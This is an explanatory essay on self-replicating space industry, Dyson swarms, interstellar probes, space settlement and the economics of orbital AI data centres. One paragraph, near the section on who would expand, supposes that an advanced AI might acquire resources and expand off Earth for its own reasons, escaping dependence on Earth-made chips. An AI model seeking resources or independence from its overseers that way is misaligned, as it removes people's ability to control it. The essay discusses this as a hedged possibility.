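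More machines may not be enough to close that gap. In *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026), Electrek's Fred Lambert describes a report of three problems: the hands break, suppliers can't keep up, and the AI can't apply what it has learned to new situations. Better AI might solve the third problem quickly. The first two are problems of physical production, and robots would have to solve them before they could build more robots without people.

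## What would it take to build industry or settle beyond Earth?

A robot factory on the Moon that ran short of motors would have to make more there or have them launched from Earth, and a growing industry would soon need more parts than anyone could afford to launch. Engineers therefore ask what share of its own parts a set of machines can make from local materials. They call this share "closure" and the parts that still have to come from Earth "vitamins".

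Even a small gap in closure means shipping a lot of cargo from Earth. Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 96 percent of its own mass, so that every copy needs four tonnes of vitamins, the parts it can't make itself. After 20 doublings there are about a million factories, which have used more than four million tonnes of cargo from Earth. With full closure, the factory would be a self-replicating system, able to build a working copy of itself from local materials and energy without that cargo. Nobody is close to building one, and according to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), no system off Earth can yet copy or repair itself without continuing supplies from home.

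### The Moon

In 1980 a NASA summer study sketched a 100-tonne lunar factory that would copy itself. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), a team at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed starting with about 7.7 tonnes of machines. This first set would consist of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, a power station and three humanoid robots.

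This seed can't copy itself, so it builds cruder machines out of poor alloys. These machines have to be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same job, but later generations regain the lost quality. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting with the machinery of the 1700s and working forward to the present, except that engineers on Earth already know how each step turned out.

| Generation | What it makes | Electronics | Who controls the robots |
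|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Arrive inside finished machines | People, mostly from Earth |
| 2 | The same, then plastics, rubbers and some chemicals | Mostly imported, plus crude local parts | People on Earth |
| 3 | More chemicals, simple fabrics, construction equipment | Circuit boards made locally, chips imported | People, with trials of autonomy |
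| 4 | Advanced layered materials, large plants | Machines for making chips | Robots, closely supervised |
| 5 | Robots and spacecraft in quantity | Chips made locally | Robots, loosely supervised |
| 6 | Everything the industry needs | All made locally | Robots, almost alone |

In the fast version, generations are two years apart and rockets deliver a total of 41 tonnes. The Moon ends up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. The slow version needs 12 tonnes from Earth but ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. From there the industry would spread to the asteroid belt. If it tripled every year, it would exceed the energy use of the United States in about 11 more years.

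These results depend on numbers that nobody has measured on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues assume that each of the eight printers makes half a kilogram of parts an hour and has power 70 percent of the time, which comes to about 24 tonnes a year. The seed's heavier successor would weigh about 19 tonnes, so building it would take roughly nine months. But commercial printers at the time managed only 0.1 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at 0.1 kilograms the same job would take almost four years. Metzger and colleagues concede that with such printers each generation might have to last ten years, during which machines would break down and operators on Earth would have to be paid. They suggest printing moulds and casting most parts instead, which seems sensible. If sunlight provides power only 40 percent of the time, the final industry is less than a tenth of the size.

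Making chips is the least proven step. Under the plan, the Moon would produce 90 percent of its electronics in the third generation and all of them by the sixth, including chips from locally built lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Metzger and colleagues expect dexterous robots to build those machines "as easily as human workers build them on Earth", but people on Earth find this extremely hard. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) points out that a modern chip plant draws on tens of thousands of specialised inputs. Older, cruder chips would need fewer, and the lunar plan relies on them at first, but nobody has listed what even a crude chip plant would have to import.

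Marinko, who spent his career in industrial metallurgy, thinks people also underestimate how hard it would be to build furnaces. A furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, and making the lining takes a furnace. He knows of no study that has worked through this loop with real process steps. When readers suggested melting metal in mid-air with magnetic fields, he accepted in *What the Comments Taught Me* (Marinko, 2026) that this would work for nickel-iron from asteroids. It doesn't help with oxides, which have to be turned into metal in a closed vessel that is hot and chemically aggressive inside. One reader from the industry guessed that a decade or two of development would solve the lining problem, and Marinko called that fair, but he has no such answer for chips.

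The first generation's products are the furthest along. NASA and the start-up Lunar Resources melted 25 kilograms of imitation lunar soil in a vacuum chamber, passed a strong current through it and collected 575 grams of oxygen in nine hours (Tomaswick, 2026, *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing*). The gas plant in the lunar plan has to produce about 28 times as much per hour. A University of Arkansas team has used a laser to fuse imitation soil into building blocks only centimetres across (Coxworth, 2026, *Laser-fused moon-dust 'Lego' bricks target extraterrestrial construction*).

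Specialists disagree about how far off self-replicating machines are. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a lunar industry that recycles its chemicals and uses only common minerals, and argues that adding asteroid material would make it fully self-sufficient. *Applied Astrobiology* (2025) describes even partly self-replicating robots as far from practical. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) think a small probe that copies 70 percent of its own mass is feasible with near-term technology if it brings its microchips along instead of making them, which is the hardest part. This could be worthwhile for missions of more than about a dozen probes, but the supply of chips would limit the number of copies.

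Transport may be one of the smaller costs. Clark estimates that landing 12 to 41 tonnes with SpaceX's Starship would cost $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion at list prices. Metzger and colleagues left out the cost of developing the machines and steering them from Earth. A related paper, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), estimates that hardware development and a lunar outpost would together cost less than 30 percent of the civil space budgets of the International Space Station partner countries. Governments could afford that, but they would have to give up many other space projects.

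### A swarm of collectors around the Sun

If machines could copy themselves fully, they could eventually use up a planet. Mercury has a mass of $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ kilograms. Starting from 100 tonnes of machines, the number of doublings needed to reach that mass is

$$n = \log_2\frac{3.3\times 10^{23}}{10^{5}} \approx 62$$

This takes 62 years at one doubling a year, Binder's headline rate for robot factories on Earth. It takes 39 years at the lunar plan's rate of tripling every year, and almost 500 at the rate industrial robots are multiplying today. Starting with 12 tonnes instead of 100 adds only three doublings, so the speed of copying matters far more than the size of the first shipment.

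The usual reason for taking Mercury apart is to build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power machines that dig up rock and throw it into space, where factories turn half of it into collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the digging speeds up. In their calculation, dismantling the planet takes 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

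A collector in this loop would quickly supply the energy needed to lift the material for another. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of it reaches the planet as useful power and that a tenth of that lifts material, which leaves 300 watts. A square metre of collector weighs 3.9 kilograms and takes 7.8 kilograms of rock to make, and lifting each kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules. At 300 watts, lifting that rock would take under three days. Turning it into a working collector in the right orbit is much slower, and they allow five years for it. They chose this figure as a cautious guess, and doubling it would nearly double the length of the project.

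They mention that Mercury's core might be hard to cool, but they don't allow for the waste heat from the power beamed to the planet. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a pseudonymous blogger calculates that if all the Sun's power ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. No known material stays solid much above 4,000. Suppose lifting the planet produces as much waste heat as useful work. Then the fastest possible schedule depends on how hot the machinery can run:

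$$t = \frac{E}{\sigma A T^4}$$

Here $E$ is the $1.8 \times 10^{30}$ joules needed to pull Mercury apart, $A$ is its surface area, $T$ is the temperature and $\sigma$ is the constant that relates temperature to radiated heat. Dismantling the planet would take at least 53 years at 4,000 kelvin, about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin, and over 13,000 years at 1,000 kelvin, which ordinary machinery might survive.

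This objection rules out the 31-year schedule but not the swarm, because a swarm doesn't need a whole planet. The calculation assumes collectors equivalent to half a millimetre of iron, but Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely design is a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a stiffer frame. If the frame were very light, the swarm would need about 1/500 as much material, and machinery at 1,000 kelvin could lift that much in about 45 years.

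Mercury may not be the best planet to mine either. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes Mars instead, because surface conditions are milder and rockets can deliver more cargo there. But sunlight is about 15 times weaker at Mars's distance from the Sun than at Mercury's, so collectors that stayed at that distance would need about 15 times the area to collect the same power.

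### The stars

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted the swarm to power the launch of probes. Their paper is mainly about why we see no alien civilisations, and they tried to sharpen that puzzle by showing that humanity could reach other galaxies. Each probe would include a replicator, the part that lands and copies itself. A fixed launcher, such as a very long electromagnetic gun, would accelerate the probe, which would carry rockets only for slowing down.

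| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Time to power all launches, 30-gram replicator | The same, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

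The times hold only if the swarm's whole output goes to the launcher. The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion case. The launch masses are for the 30-gram replicator.

The last two columns differ only because they assume different masses for the replicator. The 500-tonne figure comes from a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980, which would take 500 years to copy itself. The 30-gram figure comes from an analogy with acorns, the smallest of which weighs a gram and can build an oak that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore find it "not unreasonable" that 30 grams could hold an AI, manipulator arms and everything else a replicator needs.

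Marinko rejects this kind of analogy. Living things copy themselves easily because they can tolerate many errors and the loss of most of their offspring, and because water and air bring them materials. A probe would have to build specified parts to fine tolerances, on schedule, in a vacuum. He is right that an acorn doesn't show that a machine can do this, but it does show that physics allows very small replicators. A very advanced probe might grow its first tools biologically.

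The AI itself may also be too heavy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how much data fits into a gram of matter and conclude that a few grams would be enough to store an AI. But running it also takes power and gives off heat. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) extrapolates computing trends to 2050 and estimates that a computer as powerful as a human brain would weigh 40 tonnes and need 100 tonnes of solar cells and 100 tonnes of radiators. Other equipment brings the total to 260 tonnes, almost nine million times the mass of the 30-gram replicator. The total could be lower, since a human brain runs on about 25 watts, but nobody knows how to build an equally powerful computer that uses so little power.

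Dust is another weak point, as Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge. At 99 percent of light speed, a speck weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram would destroy a probe. Getting one probe to its destination requires launching $e^{dA\rho}$ probes, where $d$ is the distance, $A$ the probe's cross-section and $\rho$ the density of dangerous specks. For the farthest galaxies, they get 31 and round it up to 40. If $\rho$ were ten times higher, the exponent would be too, and the number of probes required would be about 700 trillion.

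Reaching the nearest star is far easier than any of this. The ratio of the probe's mass before and after slowing down is

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \exp\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(v/c)}{w}\right)$$

where $v/c$ is its speed as a share of light speed and $w$ is a measure of the rocket's performance, about 0.04 for fission. At half the speed of light the ratio is about a million. At a tenth, it is only 12.5. A 30-gram replicator would then need a probe of 375 grams, and a launcher that wasted half its energy could send it with about four days' output from a large power station. Freitas's 500 tonnes would take more than 50 years of America's present energy use.

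The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to get there, and news of its arrival would take another four to reach Earth. NASA's Voyager probes have lasted about that long, though most of their instruments have been switched off. Slower probes would take tens of thousands of years, and Marinko points out that we have almost no evidence about machines that old. Radiation damages their materials, solder joints slowly change, and the repair equipment ages too.

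### Judging designs nobody has built

Studies like these belong to exploratory engineering, which asks what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. Armstrong and Sandberg say the second question is much harder to answer than the first, so they assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that any task people can do can be automated. They allow "the next few millennia" for self-replicators and AI to arrive. The decades in their paper are counted from that point, so it doesn't support predictions of a launch in the 2030s.

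The method has had successes. JS Denain and Anson Ho, of Epoch AI, give the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian teacher who argued in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. He derived an equation relating a rocket's final speed to the speed of its exhaust. Escaping Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres a second. If the exhaust leaves at 4.5 kilometres a second, as with hydrogen and oxygen, the rocket's mass at lift-off must be about 12 times its final mass, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. At 2 kilometres a second, it must be 270 times the final mass. Arthur C. Clarke, later famous for his science fiction, described three satellites in fixed positions above the equator that could relay signals around the world, about 19 years before such a system worked. He was right about the orbits but wrongly expected the satellites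 to have crews living on board.

Denain and Ho admit that they chose these examples because they support their point. This is a serious limitation because nobody has counted the failures, and two successes in three attempts would be much stronger evidence than two in three hundred. The examples also had an advantage that most of the space designs lack. Tsiolkovsky's conclusion followed from one equation and quantities that chemists could measure. The energy needed to lift rock off Mercury can be calculated in a similar way, as can the effect of dust on a fast probe once someone has measured the dust, but the mass of a replicator and the date of the first lunar chip plant cannot.

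Exploratory engineering could also fill a gap that Denain and Ho found in forecasts like Cotra's, which is that almost nobody has estimated how hard a technology would be for AI of a stated ability. They propose choosing one technology and defining it precisely, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they can use, and then estimating how long the technology would take. Denain and Ho know of one public example, a study in which Binder found that a minimal solar power system built by abundant robots could double within weeks.

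One argument about what a superintelligence could build doesn't require predicting what it would do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build something in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the first billion failed, smarter AIs might still succeed, but both sides would learn which ability they were arguing about.

### What AI would change

Metzger and colleagues tested how much the lunar plan depends on the quality of its robots, which gives a rough idea of how much better robot control could help. If the robots assemble machines at a third of the planned speed, the cargo from Earth rises from 41 tonnes to 83, because more robots have to be sent at the start. If they work at three times the planned speed, it falls to 12 tonnes. Going from the slow case to the fast one could therefore cut the cargo by a factor of about seven. Better control would also save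 the wages of the people who steer the robots from Earth.

Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, describe how more ambitious missions demand more of a probe's AI. A probe that carries out a fixed science plan could use a system trained in advance, although that system would do badly anywhere unlike its training data. A probe that prepares a habitat for people would have to find resources, design structures to suit those resources and test what it had built. AI could help even more on Earth, by working out the furnace linings and crude chip-making processes for industry in space, which few people have studied.

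AI can't reduce the distance to a destination or the kinetic energy a payload has at a given speed. A kilogram moving at a tenth of light speed carries about 126 gigawatt-hours. Engineers using AI would also still have to wait for test results. A machine that fails on the Moon can get a redesigned part within weeks. The best opportunities to fly to Mars come about every 26 months, so five rounds of testing there, each building on the last, would take most of a decade. Five such rounds at the nearest star would take over 230 years at a tenth of light speed. Simulation could replace some rounds, but only where engineers understand the conditions well enough to simulate them.

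Very capable AI would help most with building industry or settling on the Moon, where what's missing is mainly know-how and labour, and least with doing so around other stars.

### People

None of these designs needs people on board, and keeping people alive raises further problems. Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, set out to write an optimistic guide to settling space, but *A City on Mars* (2023) argues that we know far too little to start soon.

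Radiation is the best-measured danger. NASA's Curiosity rover recorded about two-thirds of a millisievert a day on the surface of Mars. An unshielded settler would pass NASA's career limit for astronauts, 600 millisieverts, in about two and a half years. A few metres of soil would block most of the radiation, but settlers would then spend most of their lives underground.

Gravity is about a sixth of Earth's on the Moon and 38 percent on Mars. Astronauts who float for months lose bone and muscle, but nobody has spent more than about three days in partial gravity, so we can't tell whether 38 percent is enough to prevent this. We know even less about having children, since no mammal had gone from conception to birth in space when the Weinersmiths wrote. A rotating station could provide normal gravity if it had a radius of about 220 metres and turned twice a minute, but that wouldn't help people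 living on the surface of Mars.

A settlement also has to recycle its air, water and food. The best-known attempt at this was Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona where eight people spent two years from 1991. They went hungry, and the managers had to pump in oxygen. Growing food indoors also takes a lot of energy. A person needs about 120 watts of food energy. If crops store 1 percent of the light they receive in the parts people eat, each person needs 12 kilowatts of continuous light, so the 64 kilowatts that would run the lunar seed factory would grow food for about five people.

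The Weinersmiths don't rule out settlement, but they recommend decades of research first and then sending a large group, because a small colony could neither support itself nor maintain a healthy mix of genes. Enthusiasts reply that some questions can be answered only by sending people. That is true of the effects of partial gravity, though researchers could answer many questions by studying mice in a spinning laboratory, without putting a child at risk. AI couldn't speed up the final test, because it would take about 20 years to learn whether children born on Mars grow up healthy and another 20 to learn whether their own children do.

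Robert Zubrin, an engineer who has campaigned for decades to settle Mars, is much more hopeful in *The New World on Mars* (2024). He expects settlers who are short of labour to become inventive and to live partly by selling their inventions to Earth. This plan may have been reasonable if people do the inventing, but a town on Mars would lose its main export if AI on Earth can invent faster.

Robots likewise make settlement in general easier but remove the economic reason for sending people. In the 1980s the physicist Gerard O'Neill thought a space colony would need more than 10,000 people to do enough manufacturing to pay for itself. Metzger and colleagues replace those workers with robots, which could also build the shelters before anyone arrived. Without manufacturing jobs to fill, people would have to go because they wanted to live there.

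### Who would go, and who could stop them?

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that somebody would probably want to expand beyond Earth. Some groups would go for religious or moral reasons, others to escape a government they hated or to survive a disaster at home. A government might send probes ahead just to stop anyone from escaping, or to keep rivals from getting there first. Preventing expansion would require everyone capable of it to hold back. The argument gets stronger as expansion gets cheaper. It is weak today because only a few governments and companies could pay for a lunar factory, and all of them might decide to spend the money on something else.

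An AI might also expand for its own reasons. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) draws on the argument that a powerful AI would tend to acquire resources whatever its final goal, unless its designers carefully prevented this. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes how a machine civilisation could come to depend less on parts from Earth, in stages. People would have the most leverage early, while the machines still needed chips from Earth. It is uncertain whether advanced AI would behave like this, and an AI that prioritised speed might find it easier to use the factories already on Earth.

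Rivalry could also hasten expansion among people. Metzger and colleagues warn that the first country to control a self-expanding space industry could keep its lead over any later one until the solar system's resources ran short. If such industries tripled in size every year, a two-year head start would make the leader's nine times as large as its rival's. A rival that believed this would have a strong reason to hurry, or to sabotage the leader's industry while it was small enough to stop. The Weinersmiths worry about a more ordinary conflict over the few places near the Moon's poles that have both ice and nearly constant sunlight.

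Existing law would shape expansion more than prevent it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory on the Moon or any other celestial body, and makes them responsible for what their companies do there. It doesn't clearly forbid mining, and the United States and Luxembourg have passed laws that let companies own what they extract, so a lunar mine could operate under today's rules. Dismantling Mercury would be hard to reconcile with the ban on claiming it, but the treaty has no court or police force to stop a country that tried, and any country can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

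## How far has space industry got, and is AI pushing it on?

Space already has a profitable industry in relaying and collecting information, although nobody mines the Moon. SpaceX alone has more than 11,000 second-generation Starlink internet satellites in orbit, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026). AI companies could become the industry's next big customers through solar-powered orbital data centres, the one direct commercial link between today's AI and space. For this to happen, AI doesn't have to invent anything, because its developers only need to want more computing than they can conveniently get on the ground.

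The main attraction of putting data centres in orbit is sunlight. A satellite that follows the line between day and night is in the sun almost all the time, so its panels produce three to five times as much energy as the same panels at a good site on Earth, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). It also needs no connection to the electricity grid, for which developers in many parts of the United States wait up to five years. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), sent to the American satellite regulator, adds that satellites can cool themselves by radiating heat into space. But launching them costs money, and no technician can visit when a chip fails.

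### What a gigawatt would cost

Forethought compared the cost of one gigawatt of AI computing, roughly the output of a large power station, on Earth and in orbit.

Power comes first. To supply one kilowatt around the clock, panels like Starlink's would cost $1,198 and weigh 17.56 kilograms. An off-grid plant on Earth, with solar panels, batteries and a gas turbine for bad weather, would cost $5,590. The two cost the same when the launch price per kilogram is

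$$p = \frac{5{,}590 - 1{,}198}{17.56} \approx 250 \text{ dollars}$$

The result depends heavily on the gas turbine. A plant that relied on solar panels and several days' worth of batteries would cost $20,307, and space would match that at a launch price of about $1,090 per kilogram, compared with about $1,500 now. Turbine makers have backlogs of several years, so some developers may face the $20,307 cost.

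An orbital data centre needs cheaper launches than solar panels alone would, because its operator also has to launch chips, racks and radiators. The table gives Forethought's total costs for five years, with and without chips.

| One gigawatt for five years | Total ($ billion) | Without chips ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | 37.6 | 12.0 |
| Earth, solar with gas backup | 36.8 | 11.2 |
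| Earth, solar and batteries only | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 30.3 | 4.7 |

At $100 per kilogram, orbit is 5 percent cheaper than the cheapest option on Earth, a margin much too small to rely on in a model like this. The last two rows also assume that engineers make the hardware 17 and 54 percent lighter, so cheap launch alone wouldn't reach those totals.

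The possible savings are limited because the chips cost $25.6 billion whether they are on Earth or in orbit. Even if everything else in orbit were free, a company would save only about 30 percent. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the investment company SoftBank, similarly argues that electricity is too small a part of a data centre's running costs for saving it to make up for transport, maintenance and communication delays.

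### Dead chips and waste heat

About 9 percent of AI chips fail each year, judging by the experience of Meta, which trains models on large clusters. On Earth, a technician replaces them. In orbit, the losses accumulate, and after five years the share of chips lost is

$$1 - 0.91^5 \approx 0.38$$

Forethought therefore adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except chips. An operator on Earth also has to buy replacement chips, but can put them in its existing racks. An operator in orbit must launch new panels and radiators to support them. The failure rate in orbit is unknown. Radiation could raise it, while the absence of dust and humidity could lower it.

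Cooling looks like the more obvious obstacle because a vacuum has no air to carry heat away, but a panel can still lose heat as infrared light. The amount rises with the fourth power of the panel's temperature. At 20°C, a square metre of panel emits about 770 watts from its two sides. Sunlight and heat from Earth offset some of this, and Forethought put the net loss at 633 watts. A reader found that the formula underestimated the heat from Earth, and correcting it lowers the net loss to 522 watts for a satellite in low orbit. At that rate, shedding a gigawatt of heat takes about 1.9 square kilometres of panels. The correction adds only about 1 percent to the total cost.

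The weight of the panels matters more. Radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, so a gigawatt would need 77,000 tonnes of radiators, or more than 500 Starship loads. Forethought expects thin carbon-fibre panels to shed about 175 watts per kilogram, which would cut this to 38 loads. Engineers have tested similar materials on the ground, but nobody has flown such radiators at anything near the necessary scale.

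The first orbital data centres would probably run trained models rather than train new ones. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and today's laser links between satellites are far too slow for that. Answering users' requests is easier because each satellite can work on its own.

### How reuse sets the launch price

Starship, SpaceX's giant rocket, is the only vehicle that could bring launch costs down this far soon. It has two stages, a booster that lifts it off the ground and an upper stage that reaches orbit. SpaceX wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower and fly them again. In Forethought's model, the cost per kilogram is

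$$c = \frac{60/n_1 + 30/n_2 + f}{m}$$

Here the booster costs $60 million and flies $n_1$ times, and the upper stage costs $30 million and flies $n_2$ times. The cost per flight of fuel, operations and refurbishment is $f$, in millions of dollars, and the payload is $m$, in millions of kilograms.

| Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Cost per flight ($ million) | Payload (tonnes) | Cost per kilogram |
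|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95 | 200 | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | 41 | 180 | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 150 | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | 7.6 | 150 | $51 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.8 | 150 | $32 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.9 | 150 | $19 |

A rocket stage that returns reduces the payload because it has to carry fuel and equipment for landing. Most of the saving from reusing it comes from the first ten flights.

Reusing only the booster can't make orbital data centres competitive. Even if the booster lasted forever, each flight would need a new $30 million upper stage and $5 million of other costs, which would keep the price above $190 per kilogram. Getting to $100 per kilogram requires an upper stage that survives re-entry and flies again without expensive repairs. SpaceX's Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times, but they return from much lower speeds than an upper stage.

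These are SpaceX's own costs, and its customers may pay much more. Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only cheap provider of heavy launches for several years, so SpaceX would have little reason to pass on the savings to a rival such as Google. SpaceX owns an AI laboratory, xAI, which could launch its computing hardware at cost.

### Less hopeful estimates

The consulting firm BCG estimates that an orbital data centre would currently cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on Earth. Over 20 years, it would cost $660 million to $750 million per megawatt, compared with $230 million to $300 million on the ground. BCG expects the ratio to fall to about 1.5 over the next decade, and to 1.1 or 1.2 if Starship becomes fully reusable and satellites get larger and more reliable.

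Launch prices explain only some of the disagreement with Forethought. BCG says they may fall to $100 per kilogram, but its 1.5 figure assumes a fall of only two-thirds, to about $500. Launch makes up about a fifth of BCG's orbital cost, so even free launch would leave orbit about twice as expensive as Earth. Chips make up roughly half, or at least $330 million per megawatt, which is more than BCG's entire cost for a data centre on Earth. BCG must therefore be assuming that orbit uses up more chips, or more expensive ones, while Forethought assumes the same total chip cost in both places.

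BCG's forecast also depends heavily on how many satellites fail. With cheaper launch and satellites half as heavy, computing in orbit would cost 1.8 times as much as on Earth if 30 percent of satellites fail, and 1.5 times as much if 10 percent do. Nobody has run enough AI chips in orbit for long enough to know which failure rate is more realistic.

Readers of Forethought's model raised several objections that point the same way:

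- The model retires chips after five years in both places. An owner on Earth can keep old chips running while they are still useful, sell them, or replace them early if much better ones come out. A satellite has to come down on schedule.
- It allows about $4 per watt for the rest of the satellite, including propulsion, steering, communications and assembly. One reader with experience of the field put this at around a hundredth of what competitive suppliers charge today.
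- It probably overstates the cost of cooling on Earth. Forethought used about $3 billion per gigawatt, while a reader cited an American government laboratory's figure of around $0.7 billion.

The second objection to comparing satellites with buildings seems the most serious, because a satellite is far more complicated to make than a building full of server racks.

Nobody has a production line for satellites packed with AI chips. SpaceX already mass-produces satellites, and it launched about 2,500 Starlinks in 2025, but those carry modest communications equipment.

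### Starship, Starmind and Suncatcher

Starship had never reached orbit when Forethought published its model in May 2026. It did so on September 28, on its 14th test flight, and released 26 new Starlink satellites. The 15th flight took off on November 13. SpaceX had planned to catch the booster, but a fuel-system alarm made it divert to a splashdown in the Gulf of Mexico. The upper stage completed 14 orbits in 22.5 hours, and the launch tower's arms caught it the next day (Boyle, 2026, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*).

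This was the more important of the two catches for orbital data centres, since the price can't get near $100 without it. SpaceX had already caught three boosters of an older version and reused two of them, but it hasn't yet recovered one of the current version. It also hasn't shown that an upper stage can fly twice, let alone ten times. That depends largely on the heat shield, which engineers are now examining.

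On November 25, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved Starmind, SpaceX's planned constellation of up to a million orbital data centres. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit at an altitude of 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

The licence is weak evidence that SpaceX will build its million orbital data centres. It requires one satellite by November 2033, 10 percent of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, as Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. Going from 10 percent to half in three years would mean launching about 133,000 satellites a year, more than 50 times the number of Starlinks launched in 2025. SpaceX doesn't have to post a bond that it would forfeit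 if it missed these dates. The FCC also accepted its plan for avoiding debris only for orbits below 600 kilometres, and nearly all the satellites would fly higher, according to Canales (2026) in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the application, but the licence terms he cites are public.

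Astronomers objected. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed", and argued that the FCC had to consider astronomy because no other licensing agency could. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. In *Beyond the limit*, the European Southern Observatory, which runs large telescopes in Chile, calculated that no more than 100,000 satellites should orbit Earth and that all of them should be too faint to see with the naked eye. Starmind alone would reach that number by its 2035 deadline. The satellites would burn up in the atmosphere at the end of their lives. Forethought estimates that a 100-gigawatt fleet would leave 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide there as current plans for large constellations, with uncertain effects on the ozone layer.

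Google is testing the idea on a much smaller scale. Its Project Suncatcher launched its first test satellite on October 1. On October 30 the satellite ran Google's Gemma 4 language model and sent a haiku back to Earth, according to *马斯克再抛狂言：AI算力将100%搬上太空* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The start-up Starcloud had already trained a model in orbit in December 2025. These tests show that ordinary AI chips can work in space, which few engineers doubted, but not that thousands can work there for five years at a competitive price. Google's engineers estimate that matching a one-gigawatt data centre would take about 10,000 satellites, and that launch would have to cost around $200 per kilogram.

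### Musk's dates

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in early 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within "two years, maybe three". By November, he was predicting that new computing capacity in orbit would match or overtake new capacity on the ground between late 2028 and 2029, and that all AI computing would eventually move to space.

The second prediction is much harder to fulfil than the first because it requires a very high launch rate as well as a low price. Forethought cites forecasts of about 100 gigawatts of new data centres on Earth by 2030, or roughly 20 a year. BCG's figures imply that each gigawatt of data centres in orbit would weigh 20,000 tonnes. At 150 tonnes per flight, adding 20 gigawatts a year in orbit would take almost 2,700 Starship flights a year, more than seven a day. Starship reached orbit twice in 2026, and regulators have so far cleared about 145 launches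 a year.

Forethought expects orbital data centres to become competitive in three to five years if Starship stays on track, but doubts that they will provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030. In its slow scenario, 18 Starships launch about 4 gigawatts of data centres in 2031. In its fast scenario, more than 10,000 launches in a year help bring the total to as much as 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. One reader thought such a rapid increase implausible for an experimental rocket, given weather and accidents. Starship began deploying the new Starlinks in 2026, as in the fast scenario, but that scenario also requires rapid reuse by 2027, which is a much bigger step.

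Others expect a longer wait. BCG forecasts that 10 to 15 percent of the AI data centre market will be in orbit by 2040, mostly for work that can wait or that involves data governments want to keep out of foreign countries. Jeff Bezos, whose company Blue Origin has its own plans for orbital computing, thinks it will take about 20 years to become cheaper than computing on the ground. Even SpaceX warns investors in its prospectus that the business may not be commercially viable. Musk's 2029 date therefore looks very unlikely, though a small commercial fleet by then seems much more likely.

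### Does this lead towards settlement?

In its application, SpaceX called the constellation a "first step" towards a Kardashev II civilisation, one that uses its star's entire output, according to an FCC public notice (2026). If each satellite ran on 100 kilowatts, a million of them would use 100 gigawatts. The Sun produces about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, so the fleet would have to double another 52 times to use it all.

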